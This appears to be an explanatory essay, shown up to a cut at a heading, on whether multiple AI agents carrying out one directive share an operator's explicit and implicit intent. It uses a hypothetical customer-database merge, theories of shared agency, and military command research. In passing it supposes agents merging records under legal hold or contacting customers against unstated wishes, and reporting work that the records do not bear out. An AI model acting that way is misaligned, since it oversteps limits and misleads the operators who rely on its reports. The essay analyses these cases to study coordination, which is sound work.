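# Whether several AI agents given one task share the operator's stated and unstated intent

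## One written directive carried out by several separate agents

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as opening files, running programs, changing a database or sending mail. Companies that sell agents now let customers assign several of them to one job. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines a multi-agent system as one in which code coordinates several instances of a model, each with its own conversation context.

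Someone has to tell those agents what to do, and often writes it down once. The person or organisation that writes the instruction, and whose purposes it serves, is the operator. The instruction is the directive. (In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* the word "operators" is narrower and covers those who build products on the company's programming interface, as distinct from the people who use the products. Here anyone who writes the directive counts.)

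When several agents carry out one directive, each may misread it differently, so the operator may have more than one misreading to find. They may also each read it sensibly and still produce work that does not fit together. Two engineers can likewise read the same specification and come away with different ideas of how an AI system should handle edge cases, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. But engineers at the same firm usually have a history with the firm and with each other, and a newly started agent may have almost none.

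### What each agent has when it starts

An agent instance is one separate run of an AI agent. Its context is all the text it has as input when it acts: standing instructions, the directive, the contents of files it has opened, the results of its tools and any earlier messages. Two instances may use the same model, but text in one instance's context does not automatically appear in the other's, just as text typed in one word processor window does not appear in another.

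The harness is the software around the model that assembles this context and runs the tools. The term *harness engineering*, for building such software, came into use only in February 2026, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of eleven coding agents in which "harness" covers everything in an agent except the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) instead uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, but notes that several products use "harness" for both. The broad sense is more useful here, and it is close to the definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), where the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call and where the system keeps its records. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) goes further and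 treats context management as the purpose of every component, meaning that at each step the model should get everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading.

That last definition has the right emphasis for this question because the model itself retains nothing between calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it a "stateless text-completion engine". The harness sends the model the context, and the model returns text, which may include a request to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the context and sends the model the longer text. An agent's apparent memory of earlier work is text that the harness keeps and sends again. A second instance has a different context, so it receives nothing the first instance finds out unless a person or a piece of software adds it.

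The two instances share the same training. If the model has learned from its training text that careful people back up a database before changing it in bulk, both instances start with that knowledge, but neither has access to what the operator said at a meeting last Tuesday. The instances may also act differently from the same starting point, because a model's output varies from run to run even on the same task.

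A harness can give a new agent a little context or a lot, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does both. When its main agent delegates work, the new instance ordinarily starts without the conversation so far or the files the main agent has read, according to Anthropic's documentation. It gets a message from the main agent summarising the task. Most such instances also load the project's standing instruction files, but two built-in kinds skip them to save time and money. The exception is a fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation. Two forks made at the same moment share all the context up to that point, but neither sees what the other comes across afterwards.

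### The customer database

Suppose a company keeps its customer records in a database called Meridian. On a Monday, it instructs three agents to merge the duplicate records before Friday and write a report. The explicit intent is what is written in the directive: the goal, the data to work on, the deadline and the report to deliver.

The company also wants four things that it did not write down. It wants a backup kept and no customer contacted. It wants the agents to leave alone any record under legal hold, which means the record must be preserved because a court case may need it. When two records for one customer have different addresses, it wants the merged record to have the newest address.

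These four wishes are implicit intent, meaning what the operator wants or forbids, has not written down, and would affirm if asked. The last condition excludes wishes that an agent makes up and later defends as reasonable, as well as matters on which the operator has no view, such as the report's typeface. The distinction between explicit and implicit intent comes from military command theory. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, point out that two commanders could issue identical statements with very different implicit intent. For example, a second company could send the Meridian directive unchanged and want every customer telephoned.

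Some implicit intent is recoverable, meaning that an agent could work it out from material within its reach. If Meridian flags each record under legal hold, an agent that checks the fields before merging anything will find the flag. An agent could also infer that the operator wants a backup, because database administrators customarily make one before merging records, which are hard to separate afterward. It could less confidently infer from the job's evident purpose that the operator wants no customer contacted. An agent that cannot tell which of two telephone numbers is current might think of writing to the customer, and nothing in the directive forbids it. But customers do not ordinarily need to hear about the tidying of internal records.

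The address is different because another firm might prefer the one on the last paid invoice, and a third might prefer one that a clerk had verified. If no file or earlier merge shows which address this company prefers, the wish is unrecoverable, meaning that an agent may guess it but can learn it only by asking.

Agents miss many unstated requirements that they could have discovered. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 deliberately difficult scenarios around requirements that users expect but never state. The best of the 16 models they tested met every requirement in only 48.3% of the scenarios. In one scenario, which resembles the Meridian job, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space and assumes it will spare active projects and files that have no backup. The validators accepted a scenario only if an agent could discover its hidden limits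 by exploring, so the result doesn't apply to wishes that an agent can't discover that way, like the one about addresses.

Agent instances differ in which of the operator's wishes they can recover and which they would have to ask about. If one agent loses permission to read the legal-hold field, it would have to ask about a wish that the other two can still recover. Asking may also be difficult. Anthropic withholds Claude Code's tool for asking the user questions from every instance that receives delegated work, except forks. An instance without the tool can raise a doubt with the agent that launched it, but it may not do so.

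OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, acknowledges that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's whole situation or intent. OpenAI therefore sets defaults, which it describes as a "best guess" for cases where nobody has stated a preference, and advises models to favour reversible actions. On Meridian, an agent that can't ask anyone about the address might put one address in the main field, keep the other in a note, and list every such choice in the report. The agent still wouldn't know what the company wants, but a wrong guess would be easy to correct.

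### Whole, divided and interdependent work

The company could give each of the three agents the entire directive and a separate copy of Meridian, then keep one of the three merged databases. This is a wasteful way to do business, but it is the cleanest way to find out how far the agents' readings differ, because all three get the same words and the same records.

More often, one agent, the orchestrator, receives the directive, divides the task and hands the parts to other agents, called subagents. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, gives the example of a code review in which one subagent checks for security risks, another checks for gaps in the tests and a third assesses maintainability. The main agent then combines their findings. For Meridian, the orchestrator might assign each subagent the customers in one region.

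A subagent may see only the orchestrator's version of the operator's directive. Anthropic tells developers that, except with forks, the prompt is the only content they pass from the parent agent to a subagent, so it must include any decisions the subagent needs. If the company mentioned the legal holds to the orchestrator in conversation and the orchestrator left them out of its three prompts, the subagents start out knowing no more about the holds than if the company had never mentioned them. The orchestrator also interprets the directive when it decides how to divide the work. A customer who moved from the north to the south may have one record in each region, with the old address in one and the new address in the other. Neither subagent sees both records, so the duplicate remains even though both subagents did exactly what the orchestrator asked.

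Work can also be interdependent, so that one agent cannot do its part properly without knowing how another did its own. If one agent finds the duplicates, another merges them and a third writes the report, the merging agent depends on the finder's standard for a duplicate (the same person, or the same household?), and the reporting agent needs to know which pairs were left unmerged and why. Anthropic advises developers against most divisions of this sort. Its guide compares the result to a game of telephone, in which each handoff loses some of the context, and mentions an experiment in which a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer devoted more of their output to coordination than to the work. The guide gives no figures for that experiment, so the account is better treated as a practitioner's warning than as a measurement. The guide does allow that separate agents can build two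 components at once if a well-defined interface joins them. Fixing the interface settles in writing, beforehand, the points on which each part depends on the other.

### Match, agreement and mutual awareness

Asking whether the three agents "share the intent" of the directive combines several questions, which are easier to separate once "understand" and "intent" are defined for an agent. Here, both words refer to what shows in an agent's decisions. An agent understands the directive to the extent that it decides as the operator would have decided in the situations the directive bears on. Whether any inner experience accompanies those decisions can be left open, since the answer would not change what happened to the records.

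An agent's decisions are also better evidence than its own account. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A statement in the Meridian report about leaving held records untouched likewise needs to be checked against the records. A single decision is still weak evidence, because an agent can choose the newest address by luck.

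An agent matches the operator on a point when it decides that point as the operator would have. Suppose agents A, B and C each have the whole directive and a separate copy of Meridian. Agent A notices that some records are flagged for legal hold and skips them, while B and C merge them. A matches the operator on this point but disagrees with B and C, and none of the three knows what the others did.

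Agreement between agents means that they decide a point in the same way, whether or not they are right. Suppose all three agents keep the oldest address because the model they run on tends to treat the oldest record as the original. They agree, but all of them are wrong, and again none knows about the others. An operator who found the same addresses in all three databases might well assume, wrongly, that the addresses were correct.

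How often agents agree with each other can vary widely while each agent's chance of matching the operator stays the same. Anthropic calculates that an agent which succeeds in 75% of trials will succeed in all of three trials about 42% of the time (0.75³). If each agent in the legal-hold example has a 75% chance of sparing the held records, and the three chances are independent, all three agents spare them about 42% of the time and all three merge them about 1.6% of the time (0.25³), so they agree in roughly 44% of cases. Independence is a doubtful assumption for instances of one model, which may well share blind spots. At the other extreme, if the three always decide alike, they agree every time and are all wrong together in 25% of cases.

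If the operator has one answer in mind and every agent gives it, the agents necessarily agree. But if the operator would accept more than one answer, each agent can give an acceptable answer and still disagree with the others. For example, each duplicate record has its own customer number, and the company may not care whether the lower or the higher number survives, provided that all of Meridian follows one rule. If the subagent for the north keeps the lower number and the subagent for the south keeps the higher, each choice is acceptable on its own, but the merged database is a nuisance to everyone who uses it.

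Mutual awareness means that each agent knows what the others have understood, and knows that they know what it has understood. Suppose the three agents can exchange messages. Agent A announces that it will keep the oldest address, B that it will keep the address with the most fields filled in, and C that it will keep the one from the record with the most edits. Each acknowledges the other two messages, then follows its own rule. The agents are mutually aware but do not agree on which address to keep, and none of their rules matches the operator's intent.

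According to Anthropic, a Claude Code instance that can send messages may start with a list of the other named agents in the session. The list gives it names to write to but no information about how those agents have read the task. If agent A sends agent B its rule for handling pairs of records and gets no acknowledgement, B may know the rule, but A has no grounds for relying on that when it handles the next pair.

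## Theories of shared intent in human groups

Since the late 1980s, philosophers have argued about what distinguishes people who act together from people who happen to do the same thing at the same time. Computer scientists drew on that debate when they wrote rules for cooperating programs. Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two defence researchers in Canada, built a separate theory after a year of talking to military commanders. None of them had language models in mind, but they all state conditions for sharing an intention, and we can ask whether the three Meridian agents would meet them.

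The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells a standard example from the philosopher John Searle. It starts to rain in a park, and everyone there runs to the same shelter. On another day, a dance troupe performs a piece in the park that consists of exactly those movements. Only the dancers are doing something together, and Searle attributes the difference to what the participants intend.

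Three agents that each have the whole directive and a separate copy of Meridian, and no word of each other, resemble the people in the rain. The same cause sends them all the same way. (For an agent, as before, "intends" describes a pattern in its decisions, including how it would decide if circumstances changed.)

### Bratman's meshing plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that people can act together with only ordinary individual intentions, provided those intentions connect in the right way. He starts from how one person plans. Someone who decides to visit her sister in Boston next month has an unfinished plan. She must still buy a ticket, she can't buy one to Paris for the same days, and she can leave the ride from the airport until later. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Bratman argues that several people's unfinished plans can constrain one another in much the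 same way.

An earlier statement of his conditions dates from 1993, and Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, an online text, quotes it. In slightly plainer words, you and I share an intention to do something if:

- each of us intends that we do it;
- each of us intends that we do it because of both these intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh;
- all of this is common knowledge between us.

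A subplan is the detail that each person adds to the shared plan. Subplans mesh if they can all be carried out together. If you and I both intend that we paint the house, but you plan to paint all of it green, I plan to paint all of it purple, and neither of us intends to give way, we don't share an intention in Bratman's sense.

He requires each person to *intend* that the subplans mesh. He doesn't explicitly require that they actually do, as a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Agents' subplans can easily mesh without any agent intending it. Suppose the subagents for the north and the south both keep the lower customer number because the model they run on tends to. Their subplans mesh by luck. If the southern subagent then found that the lower numbers belonged to closed accounts and switched to the higher ones, nothing would lead the northern subagent to switch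 as well.

By 2022 Bratman's list had grown to five items, which he illustrates with two people travelling to Boston. Each intends that they travel there together. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention, so throwing the other person into the boot of the car doesn't count. Each intends that their subplans mesh and that they respond to one another along the way. Each will keep the intention, other things equal, only as long as the other does. Finally, these facts are largely out in the open, meaning that each person could learn them from evidence. This seems weaker than requiring common knowledge.

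The Meridian agents could meet only some of these conditions. If the directive mentions no other agents, agent A can't intend that "we" merge the records, because it has no information that the others exist. Adding a sentence about them to the directive would fix this. Agent A could then also try to make its work fit with theirs, for instance by choosing the most conventional option wherever the directive leaves a choice. But it couldn't respond to anything they did, since nothing they did would reach its context. If the company shut B and C down, A would keep merging records.

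Messages would make all five items possible but would not guarantee any of them. The three agents that each announced a different address rule, and then followed their own, were able to communicate but lacked the intention to mesh their plans.

Some philosophers doubt whether anyone can intend that *we* do something. David Velleman argued that to intend something is to settle whether it happens, so if I can settle whether we dine together, you have no say in it. Bratman's answer relies on each of us predicting the other. If your intention will persist as long as mine does, I can be confident that we'll dine together if I keep to mine, and you can be equally confident about me. Two instances of one model might predict each other fairly well, at least while their contexts are similar. But in Bratman's account, the parties are confident because each would drop the plan if the other did, and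 the intentions of separately started agents don't depend on each other in this way.

A more common complaint is that the conditions are too demanding. Few people who paint a house together think about the causal role of each other's intentions. Bratman replies that the complicated contents can stay tacit. A person may consciously think only "we're doing this", while the rest shows in how she is disposed to act, such as saying "oh darn it!" when she notices she has got in the other's way. This reply suits AI agents, since this report already treats their intentions as a matter of their decisions. Whether agent B intends to mesh its plans with A's depends on what B does when it learns of A's rule, and a sentence about teamwork in B's output is weak evidence.

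Bratman adds that his conditions are meant to be sufficient for shared intention, and he doesn't claim they are necessary. Other mechanisms might also produce it. So a group of agents that doesn't meet one of his conditions may still share an intention, and concluding that it doesn't share one would take a further argument.

Of Bratman's conditions, common knowledge has drawn the most criticism from philosophers who share his general approach. *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency* argues that philosophers who explain joint action in terms of individual intentions have mostly taken this condition for granted and should drop it. On this view, people can be jointly responsible for what they do, and can treat each other as partners rather than tools, without common knowledge. If this is right, AI agents without common knowledge could still act jointly. The operator might still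 want them to have something like it, because an agent that merges records needs grounds for relying on the agent that found the duplicates.

### Searle's graduates and Gilbert's walkers

Searle thinks no arrangement of individual intentions amounts to a shared intention. He imagines a class of business school graduates who have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, which holds that people who pursue their own interests end up benefiting everyone. Each graduate intends to do his part in helping humanity by pursuing his selfish interests, and may believe that the others intend the same. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller's analysis, which is built from such individual intentions and beliefs, seems to imply that the graduates are acting together, but Searle says they plainly aren't.

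In Searle's second version, the only change is that the graduates meet on their last day and make a solemn pact to help humanity by each pursuing his own interests. Their later careers might be identical to those in the first version, but each graduate now pursues his career as his part of something they are doing together. He concludes that each has a "we-intention", a kind of intention that doesn't reduce to "I intend" plus beliefs about other people.

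Parallel agents closely resemble the graduates without a pact. Instances of one model have had the same training, and the company has given them the same purpose. Each might correctly assume that the others will go about it in a similar way, though they have made no agreement with each other. The lack of an agreement might make no visible difference while the work goes well. But suppose agent B discovers that many apparent duplicates are parents and children who share a name and address. If B is only doing a job that others are also doing, it corrects its own copy and carries on. If it is doing its part of a joint job, it has a reason to tell A and C.

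Searle's we-intention is a poor test of sharing because one person can have it alone. Someone who thinks he is helping a stranger push a stalled car intends that *we* push the car, even if the stranger is only leaning on it to stretch. Similarly, an agent whose context says "you are one of three agents working on this" could make decisions that fit a we-intention even if the operator never started the other two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle says little about how different people's we-intentions must relate to each other, but an operator with three agents mainly needs to know about that relation.

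Margaret Gilbert starts from the relation between people who act together. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack strides ahead so fast that she can't keep up, Sue is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert infers that Jack owes it to Sue to keep to a pace she can manage. She explains this obligation by a joint commitment, which people create when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others. Nobody can cancel a joint commitment alone, so Jack needs Sue's agreement to leave the walk, and a passer-by can't release him in her place.

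Bratman accepts that people who act together usually have obligations to each other but denies that they must. In his example, two people raid a village together, and one is lazy about looking for loot. Because the raid is immoral, the lazy one can't have a moral obligation to look harder, yet the two are still acting together. Gilbert answers that the obligation is of a different, non-moral kind, and that it holds even for a partner who was coerced into joining. In 2022 Bratman offered the example of a string quartet whose members have all been reading Ayn Rand and insist that they owe each other nothing. He says they still play in time because each intends that they play the piece and adjusts to the others. The example is hard to rebut if the question is what explains the coordination, but it doesn't show that a player could leave mid-performance without wronging anybody.

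Many philosophers also find Gilbert's rule against withdrawing unilaterally too strict, and some find her theory circular, because exchanging expressions of readiness already looks like something people do together. Her account has one advantage here, since an operator may well start more than two agents. Bratman sets groups larger than two aside as a complication, whereas Gilbert writes in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that her view has no problem with them.

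The Meridian agents have no joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. They have not expressed to each other a readiness to commit jointly, and the company can stop any of them without consulting the rest. If one agent merges records that are under legal hold, the company can object to the result, and only the company can waive the requirement. The agents are roughly like contractors working for the same client. This arrangement is harmless when each agent has its own copy of the database, but it does harm when one agent finds duplicates, another merges them and a third writes the report, and one of them gives up without telling the others.

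### Goals that nobody may quietly drop

Around 1990, the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque wrote a definition that deals with this. They begin with a single agent, which has a *persistent goal* to bring about a state of affairs, p, if it believes that p isn't yet true, wants p to become true, and will keep wanting this until it believes that p has come true, that p can never come true, or that p no longer matters. Whether p matters depends on a further condition, q. On Meridian, p might be that no customer has two records, and q that the company still uses the database.

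Cohen and Levesque define a weaker state for the individual, because a joint goal requires more than every member having this persistent goal. If that were enough, a member that privately discovered that p is impossible could drop the goal at once while the others went on counting on it. An agent has a *weak goal* with respect to its team if it is still pursuing p in the ordinary way, or if it has come to believe that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and now has the goal of making that mutually believed. A group mutually believes something when all its members believe it, all believe that all believe it, and so on without end.

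A team then has a *joint persistent goal* to bring about p when:

1. the members mutually believe that p is not yet true;
2. they mutually believe that all of them want p to become true;
3. until they mutually believe that p is true, impossible or irrelevant, they continue to mutually believe that each of them has p as a weak goal.

Suppose that on Wednesday the agent looking for duplicates reads a new court order that freezes the entire database. It may stop looking for duplicates, since p is now out of reach, but it must then tell the merging agent and the reporting agent, and keep at this until the team mutually believes that p is out of reach. The same duty applies if an agent finds that someone finished the job last month, or that the company is about to scrap Meridian.

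An operator can check for this by observing what an agent does between discovering that its task is pointless and stopping. Agents that can't communicate with each other can't do what the definition requires. A subagent that can write only to its orchestrator can do part of it, but the other agents will learn of the discovery only if the orchestrator passes it on.

The definition assumes a single goal, p, for the whole team. Cohen and Levesque work in formal logic, where a proposition means the same thing to everyone who has it as a goal, but an operator writes "merge the duplicate records" in English. If the agent finding duplicates counts two records for the same person as duplicates, and the agent merging them counts two records for the same household, they have different goals from the same instruction. Each could report faithfully on its own p, and the others would misread the report.

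### Plans with gaps in them

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus pay more attention to how a group fills in the details. Their 1996 theory of *SharedPlans* revises an earlier version by Grosz and Candace Sidner. The earlier version avoided any irreducible we-intention, but it covered only activities that break down directly into one-agent actions. It also didn't adequately cover commitment or agents that know only part of how to do something.

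Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending *to* do an action from intending *that* something be the case. Only the merging agent can intend to merge a pair of records, but the finding agent can intend that the merge succeed. That intention commits the finding agent to avoid actions that would interfere and gives it a reason to help. A group has a full SharedPlan when it meets three conditions. Its members mutually believe that they all intend that the group do the job. They agree on a recipe, which consists of the steps and the constraints on them. For every step, they have someone who can do it and whose success the others intend.

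Few groups start with all of that. The theory therefore also defines a partial SharedPlan, in which the recipe may lack steps and some steps may have nobody to do them. The members must already share a commitment to completing the plan together. The Meridian agents could begin work without an agreed standard for a duplicate as long as they had agreed, for example, that the agent finding duplicates would propose a standard and that the agent merging them would not start until it had accepted that standard.

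Of the accounts so far, this one comes closest to how operators write directives. It also explains the trouble with agents that start separately. All three receive the same unfinished plan, which lacks a rule about addresses, and because they have no common way to fill that gap, each fills it separately.

Grosz and Kraus also allow a member to contract out an action to someone who need not share the group's plan, just as an electrician can wire a kitchen without joining the family's project of moving house. Many subagents are in this position. The arrangement is acceptable, but whoever writes the contract has to be more thorough, because a contractor with no part in the larger plan has less to go on when the contract doesn't cover a situation.

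### The coordinated-attack problem

Several of these definitions call for common knowledge or mutual belief. A group has common knowledge of a fact if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Mutual awareness, as defined earlier, stops after the second step. In 1978, the database researcher Jim Gray described a problem that shows why messages over an unreliable channel can't produce common knowledge, and Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses later worked out how the problem relates to knowledge.

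Two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses his army, so neither will attack unless he is certain that the other will too. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may catch. General A sends word to attack at dawn. If the messenger gets through, General B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows. B sends back an acknowledgement. If that gets through, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that it arrived, so he can't be sure that A will attack. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but however many arrive, the last sender can't be sure that his message did.

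A cleverer exchange of messages wouldn't help. Suppose some scheme sometimes led the generals to attack but never left one to attack alone, and consider the case in which they attack after the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last of these messages can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. If it doesn't arrive, the other general must attack too, because the scheme never leaves one to attack alone. The generals then attack after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that this was the fewest. The scheme can therefore work only if they attack even when no messages arrive, which means that they settled the matter before they parted.

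A harness can deliver messages more reliably than a messenger crossing a valley on foot. But even if the harness never drops a message, delivery only puts text into agent B's context, and agent A can't be certain that B will take account of that text when deciding what to do.

People act without certainty in practice, and agents can too. The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet defined a weaker condition, *common p-belief*, in which everyone believes a fact with at least probability p, everyone believes with at least probability p that everyone does, and so on. (This p is unrelated to Cohen and Levesque's goal.) Suppose agent A sends B a rule for choosing between customer numbers, 1% of messages are lost, and B follows any rule it receives. A can follow the rule without waiting for a reply, and the two will choose differently only if the message is lost. If A sends it three times and the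 losses are independent, they will choose differently once in a million times, which is reliable enough for customer numbers even though neither agent is ever certain.

Before a step that the agents can't undo, such as deleting the old records, A can wait for an acknowledgement. A lost message then delays the work but leaves the records intact. Database software does something similar when either all of several machines must record a payment or none may. Once a machine has reported that it is ready, it waits for the coordinator's decision, however long that takes.

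The generals could also have agreed on everything before they separated. Similarly, the operator on Meridian can put the rule in the directive, along with a sentence saying that all three agents have the same text. Each agent then has good grounds to believe that the others have read the rule and that they believe it has too. This depends on the harness giving every agent the text. Some of Claude Code's built-in subagents skip the project's standing instruction files, so an agent that assumed everyone had read those files would be wrong. Even perfect common knowledge of a text's wording doesn't guarantee that the agents interpret it the same way. If "duplicate" suggests a person to one agent and a household to another, each can know that the other has read the word and still be mistaken about what the other will do.

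### Common intent in command theory

Military commanders have long had to rely on subordinates who are out of reach and facing situations their orders didn't cover. Pigeau and McCann made this the centre of their theory. They define command and control as "the establishment of common intent to achieve coordinated action" (quoted in a chapter by David Bryant, Ann-Renée Blais and Joseph Baranski in Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent*, 2008). Most command and control research in the early 1990s dealt with information and communication systems. The commanders Pigeau and McCann met valued these systems but considered human skills much more important to a mission.

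Common intent has an explicit part, which a commander states in orders, briefings and answers to questions, and an implicit part, which subordinates bring with them. *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning* (Farrell, 2004) gives the example of an order to capture a hill. The implicit part might be to capture it with minimal damage or using only the air force.

Pigeau and McCann draw intent as a pyramid, with explicit intent as the small tip and three layers of implicit expectations below it. The top layer is personal expectations, which come from a person's own experience. The next is military expectations, which come from doctrine and tradition, and the base is cultural expectations, including moral values and ideas of the national interest. They hold that the lower layers have more influence on what a subordinate does. Commanders can share explicit intent by talking, but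 sharing implicit intent takes education, training and time spent among colleagues, and people absorb much of it without noticing.

Instances of one model bring the same bottom layer to every job because they share their training. A company's own habits correspond to the military layer, and an agent has only those that appear in its context. The agents have almost no experience with this particular operator. The company's preference for the newest address is one of its habits. A clerk who had worked there for six months would probably know about it without being able to say who told her.

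Pigeau and McCann think that no commander could write down their whole intent. Orders have to end so that action can begin. Readers also interpret each sentence using things that nobody has stated, so a longer order gives them more to interpret. And an open-ended task has unlimited possible solutions, of which the bad greatly outnumber the good. The Meridian directive could forbid the agents to telephone customers, write to them, or publish their addresses, and there would still be no limit to the bad solutions it had not forbidden.

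Pigeau and McCann, in *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control*, also point to the work-to-rule, a form of industrial action in which employees do only what their written duties require. It is effective because most businesses depend on their staff to solve small problems that no rule covers. An agent that merges records under legal hold because it was told to merge duplicates is also working to rule, though not in protest. The industrial example shows only that businesses' existing rules are incomplete. The claim that nobody could write complete rules rests on the argument about unlimited solutions, which seems sound for open-ended tasks but much weaker for narrow ones such as renaming a column, where an operator could probably state everything that matters.

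Pigeau and McCann concede that complete common intent is probably out of reach for people too, since it would take a unit made up of clones of the commander. Three instances of one model are something like clones of each other but not of the operator, so their agreement with each other is poor evidence of common intent with the company.

The gap may narrow over time for people. Peder Beausang asked 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders to graph how much effort they would spend making their intent clear during a twelve-month operation. Most drew a high level for the first four to six months and a marked drop after that. Pigeau and McCann suggest that by then the commanders trusted their subordinates to infer the rest. The graphs record commanders' estimates, so they are weak evidence of what the subordinates understood. But agents that start each job with a fresh context can't build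 up this understanding over time unless someone writes down what earlier agents learned.

Bryant, Blais and Baranski warn that the theory can become circular, because it treats common intent as essential to good command and then defines good command as whatever common intent improves. To avoid this, researchers need a measure of common intent that doesn't depend on whether the mission went well. They say the layers of the pyramid and much else in the framework also need testing.

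Applying the theory to AI agents also conflicts with one of its founding assumptions. Pigeau and McCann hold that "only humans command", partly because an automated system can't accept responsibility for what it does. A commander who hands authority to such a system remains responsible for actions they no longer control. This is a serious objection when deciding who is responsible if an agent acts on a record it should have left alone. The distinction between explicit and implicit intent is still useful for asking whether the agent would have left the record alone.

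### One document, several readings

All these theories treat a difference in understanding as a problem, at least when it affects the work. In 1989 Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described how people involved with the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley got a great deal done in its early decades without settling their differences. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur naturalists wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared, and the trappers who supplied many of the animals wanted to be paid.

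The amateurs, trappers and biologists cooperated through what Star and Griesemer called *boundary objects*, which each group could use in its own way but all of them recognised as the same thing. One was a map of California. The amateurs' maps showed trails and campsites and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline. Another was the standard form, on which a trapper could record where and when he had caught an animal without having any opinion about evolution. Grinnell could use the record whatever the trapper's reasons for making it.

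In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to work that people and AI agents do together. They argue that access to the same information doesn't give collaborators a shared basis for action, since a plan can sit unchanged in a shared folder after it has stopped mattering. They also argue that collaborators can know different things, and even disagree, as long as they understand their differences well enough to coordinate. The evidence is modest, consisting of two qualitative studies of teams and the researchers' experience with their own shared workspace. They describe this evidence as illustrating a framework that nobody has yet tested.

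Star and Griesemer's case suggests that shared intent is less necessary than the philosophers claim, but that it is still needed in some places. Grinnell let the trappers think what they liked about the animals but was strict about how they preserved them and what they wrote down. A list of duplicate pairs could work the same way on Meridian. The merging agent could read it as a list of jobs and the reporting agent as a set of figures, and neither would need to share the other's view. Both would still have to understand the legal-hold column the same way, because if the merging agent read it as a comment, it would merge records that the company has to preserve.

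## Experiments on people who carry out one order

Officers in one army learn the same tactics from the same manuals, and many work for months under the commander whose orders they carry out. They should be better able than most people, or any newly started agent, to act on what a commander wanted but did not write. Lawrence Shattuck, an American officer who taught behavioural science at West Point, and David Woods, of Ohio State University, tested how well officers do this.

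### Four battalions and events the order had not foreseen

*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes an experiment with four active-duty US Army battalions. Each battalion commander took part with four subordinate company commanders, so 16 officers received orders.

The battalion commanders received an order from brigade, the level above, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. They and their staffs had a week to turn this into an order for the battalion, including a statement of the commander's intent. The company commanders had another week to write their own orders, which they then briefed back to the battalion commander. The battalion commanders knew what the researchers were studying, but the company commanders thought they were practising writing orders.

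An investigator then read all the orders and invented two events for each battalion. In one, a company couldn't carry out its assigned task but could still help achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company finished its task more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The written plan didn't specify a response to either event, but according to Shattuck and Woods, the intent statement contained enough information to choose one.

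Each battalion commander said how the company commanders should respond to two events. The company commanders, who hadn't heard this, thought aloud on video while they decided what to do. The battalion commander then watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched. Sixteen company commanders each responded to both events, for a total of 32 decisions.

The battalion commanders counted 17 of the 32 as matches, or 53%. Shattuck and Woods removed six of these. In three, the company commander had stayed in place, as the battalion commander wanted, but only after misreading the available information. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, but the battalion commander had counted it as a match because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That leaves 11 of 32, or 34%, the figure Shattuck and Woods give in their summary.

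The first deduction seems right, because an officer who stays put by mistake has matched the commander by luck and may well not do so next time. The second is more doubtful. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command*, objects that the battalion commanders seem to have compared each response with their own course of action, although a commander's intent usually leaves room for several. Some of the 15 responses they rejected may also have been within their intent. Restoring the three they accepted and leaving out only the lucky ones gives 14 of 32, or 44%, and re-examining the 15 could raise that figure. Similarly, an operator who marks agents' work against the one solution they had in mind could fail work they would have been content with.

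Thirty-two decisions is also a small sample. Even if they had been independent, 11 matches would give a 95% interval of about 20% to 52% for the true rate. They weren't independent, since each company commander made two of the decisions and each battalion commander judged eight. The officers only said what they would do, in conditions probably easier than a battle. But none of these limitations supports the assumption that trained officers nearly always get it right, because even by the commanders' own generous count, barely over half of the decisions matched.

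The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longer didn't do noticeably better. Sixteen officers are too few to rule out a benefit. But the senior commanders in Beausang's study expected to spend far less effort explaining themselves after four to six months, and they may have been relying on an understanding that hadn't developed.

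The briefing back didn't prevent the mismatches either. Every battalion commander had already heard every company commander present a plan. An officer can evidently explain a plan acceptably and still choose differently from the commander once the plan fails.

### What the successful officers did

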